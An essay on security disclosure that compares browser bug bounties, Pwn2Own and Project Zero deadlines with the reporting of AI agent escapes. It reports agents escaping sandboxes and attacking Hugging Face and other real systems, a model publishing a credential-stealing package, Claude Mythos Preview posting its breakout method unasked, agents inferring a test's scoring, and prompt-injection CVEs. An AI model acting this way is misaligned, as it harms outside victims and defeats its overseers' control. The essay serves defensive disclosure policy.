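Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $20,000 for a sandbox escape. Researchers may assume that an attacker already controls the content process, so they need to show only how the attacker would get from there to the parent process. Mozilla doesn't require a finished exploit.

Mozilla goes further for the libraries it confines with RLBox. A researcher can plant a memory error in the library, instead of finding a real one, and then try to break out. Mozilla pays for a successful escape as it would for a high-impact flaw, up to $3,000. It began paying for such bypasses in December 2021, when it first shipped RLBox on all its platforms.

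Mozilla pays researchers for escaping the spellchecker's sandbox even if they haven't found a flaw in the spellchecker itself. Without this rule, researchers couldn't earn anything by studying the sandbox while the spellchecker had no known flaws, and Mozilla might learn of an escape only when someone had found a flaw in the spellchecker as well. Paying for escapes separately gets the sandbox tested before it is needed.

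The same approach would suit AI agents. A developer could give researchers an agent that obeys every hostile instruction and pay them if it escapes the sandbox. The developer could then test the sandbox without waiting for someone to find a prompt injection that works on the current model.

### Pwn2Own

In the Pwn2Own contest, researchers attack up-to-date products in front of judges, with three attempts of ten minutes each. In May 2026 the organiser, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, offered $175,000 for escaping the sandbox of Chrome or Edge and $75,000 for taking over only the renderer process.

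That year it added a category for coding agents, with prizes of $40,000 for attacks on Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex and $30,000 for attacks on Cursor. An attack had to start with something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a code repository, and end with the contestant's code running outside the agent's sandbox and permissions. The rules excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its training) unless they crossed a security boundary. They also excluded third-party tools that didn't come with the agent and attacks that worked only when the user had switched off permission checks.

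The contest ran the agents with their default settings. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so attacks on Claude Code presumably had to get past only its permission system. The contest tested the setup most customers use, but it gave researchers no reason to attack the sandbox, which is the stronger boundary.

*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports the first day's results. One researcher combined four flaws to escape from Edge, while a team from Compass Security needed only one to exploit Codex. Two attacks are too few to measure how much harder browsers are to break than AI agents, but the prizes also suggest that browsers are harder.

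Contestants earned less for two other successful attacks, one on Claude Code and one on Codex, because the vendors already knew about the flaws they used. Contest products run the latest available version, so the vendors had evidently not yet shipped fixes. Customers might therefore find these results more worrying than the new flaws.

Vendors get 90 days to fix the flaws that contestants demonstrate at Pwn2Own before the details become public (Paganini, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day One*, 2026). The Berlin 2026 contest paid $1,298,250 for 47 new flaws over three days. It also reportedly ran out of room for the first time, and some of the researchers it turned away published the flaws they had found, including some in Firefox and AI products (Hackread, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days*, 2026).

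### Do deadlines speed up fixes?

A vendor that receives a private report can ignore it. Google's Project Zero team tries to prevent this by setting a deadline. Under the policy in Google Project Zero (2019), a vendor has 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the report 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise, the team publishes at the deadline. The vendor gets only seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

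The 30-day wait dates from 2021. The Record's *Google's Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion* points out that Google's Chrome team was already withholding details of fixed bugs for the same reason, while Project Zero had not given other companies this extra time.

Since July 2025, the team has announced the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that some fixes are slow to pass from one company to another. For example, a chip maker may fix its driver, but the phone maker that uses the driver may take months to pass the fix on. An early announcement lets the phone maker ask the chip maker about the fix.

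The evidence that deadlines work is encouraging but thin. Fixes took about six months when Project Zero began in 2014, and vendors later fixed 97.7% of the flaws it reported within its 90-day deadline, according to SoftwareReviews' *Project Zero Extends Its Vulnerability Disclosure Agreement to 90 Days*. No comparison group of vendors got the same reports without a deadline. Software companies were also getting better at releasing updates during those years, so they would probably have become somewhat faster anyway. A deadline can even slow a fix if a vendor that could finish in 20 days treats 90 as the target.

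Disclosure deadlines probably still have some effect. A vendor that misses one has to explain to its customers why an outsider has published the details of an unfixed flaw in its product. The four Chrome flaws that waited more than 90 days suggest that even a vendor with a large security team lets some reports wait when no outsider has set a deadline, although those flaws may just have been hard to fix.

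AI has made the 30-day wait less useful. An attacker who can get a model to turn a public code change into an exploit, as Epoch AI did with Firefox, doesn't need the report.

### Rewards for attacks on agents

Google set up a separate reward programme for its AI products in 2025 and added AI features to the Chrome programme, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Google pays for reports of prompt injections that cause a security problem for someone else, such as an agent changing a victim's account or leaking their data, but not for getting a chatbot to say something offensive.

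OpenAI opened a programme in March 2026 for reporting safety problems, including prompt injections against its agents. To qualify, an attack has to work at least half the time. This rule excludes reports that nobody can reproduce, but also attacks that rarely work and are still useful to someone who can keep trying.

Both programmes exclude ordinary jailbreaks, as Pwn2Own does. This is reasonable if the goal is to test whether an agent's boundary holds, because a model can produce prohibited text without gaining unauthorised access to anything.

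Some flaws in agents get CVE numbers, including flaws that rely on prompt injection. CVE-2025-59536, in Claude Code, let a project run commands before the user had agreed to trust it. CVE-2025-32711, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract a company's data by emailing a prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything.

These numbers work best when there is a faulty version and a corrected one. If a developer trains a model to resist one wording of an attack but another wording still works, it is hard to say when the flaw was fixed or which version is safe. Some reports also get no number because the vendor doesn't accept that there is a flaw. Anthropic closed the report about Cowork's escape on Macs as "informative", and the companies whose AI browsers Trail of Bits attacked declined coordinated disclosure.

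Customers can't fill this gap from what developers publish. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which researchers at several universities released in February 2026, covers 30 widely used agents. Of these, 25 had no published results from their developers' own safety tests, and 23 had none from outside testers. Many of these developers may run tests without publishing the results. The index also predates the incidents of that summer, which may have changed what some companies publish.

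### Escapes that outsiders can't test

Nobody outside OpenAI could have tested its research environment in a contest. When an agent escapes from a developer's internal systems, the public learns of it only if the developer reports it or lets an investigator in, or if a victim notices.

Victims can't be relied on to detect an escape or identify its source. Hugging Face noticed its intruder in July, but didn't know that it was a group of OpenAI's agents. After OpenAI explained what had happened, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found that its models had also attacked real systems. CoSAI (2026), an industry group that works on AI security, notes that the affected organisations hadn't detected these attacks. In one case, an Anthropic model published a software package that stole login credentials, and the package ran on 15 systems within an hour.

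Anthropic disclosed these incidents nine days after OpenAI disclosed its own. Anthropic deserves credit for checking its records and publishing what it found, but it already had those records and apparently wouldn't have checked them that month without OpenAI's disclosure.

Developers also choose how prominently to report an escape. In April, a simulated user asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to break out of a restricted test computer. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic reported this in a footnote in a long document about the model. It added that the computer was separate from the system holding the model's weights and that the model had not fully escaped containment.

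The software flaws that OpenAI's agents used to escape are in the public CVE catalogue. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, published their CVE numbers six days after OpenAI's announcement, so other companies that use Artifactory could fix their copies. There is no equivalent catalogue for the other causes, such as the shared login or the decision to continue testing after an alert.

### What the law requires

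California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face apparently met neither condition. It might have qualified under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke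 it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether its agents' behaviour met that standard.

The public sees little of what developers report. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out.

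The five-day rule appears to fit the Hugging Face attack much better than California's definition does. But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the model mainly responsible for the attack was unreleased, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack in Europe. These reports also go to officials, and the rules don't require anyone to publish them.

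On 9 November 2026, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the newest and loosest of these promises. The Next Web reported that the signatories will share alerts about serious incidents and allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadline for alerts. Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign.

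### Does publishing escapes help the next one?

A detailed account of an escape could help both criminals and future agents, which might read it in their training data or find it online. OpenAI's agents have already used a published paper to infer how their hacking test might be scored.

Secrecy wouldn't stop all of this. CoSAI describes a test in which several models found a gap in their sandbox that the Linux kernel's own documentation had warned about for years. The models may well have learned about the gap from that warning, which is an argument for secrecy, but the people who built the sandbox could also have read it and closed the gap, which is an argument for disclosure.

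Browser vendors deal with the same problem by publishing after a fix. In one respect this is easier for a developer's internal systems, because OpenAI can fix its own research environment directly, while Google has to wait for billions of people to restart their browsers. After the fix, the details mainly endanger other organisations that have made the same mistake, which also have the most to gain from hearing about it. Anthropic's search of its old test runs is the best example of that gain. Mozilla did something similar in 2025, when it found a flaw in Firefox because Google had just fixed one like it in Chrome.

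Prompt injections are harder to disclose, because a developer may never have a complete fix to wait for. It makes sense to withhold the exact wording of an attack that still works, but the developer can still publish how often the attack succeeds and what the agent could reach. Customers need this information to decide what access to give the agent.

Developers could adapt Project Zero's newest rule to serious escapes. A developer could announce within a week that an agent had escaped, which boundary had failed and whether anyone else was affected, then publish the technical details once it and any other affected companies had fixed the flaws. The first announcement would reveal very little that an attacker could use, but it would give other developers a reason to check their own logs, which a confidential report to a government office would not.
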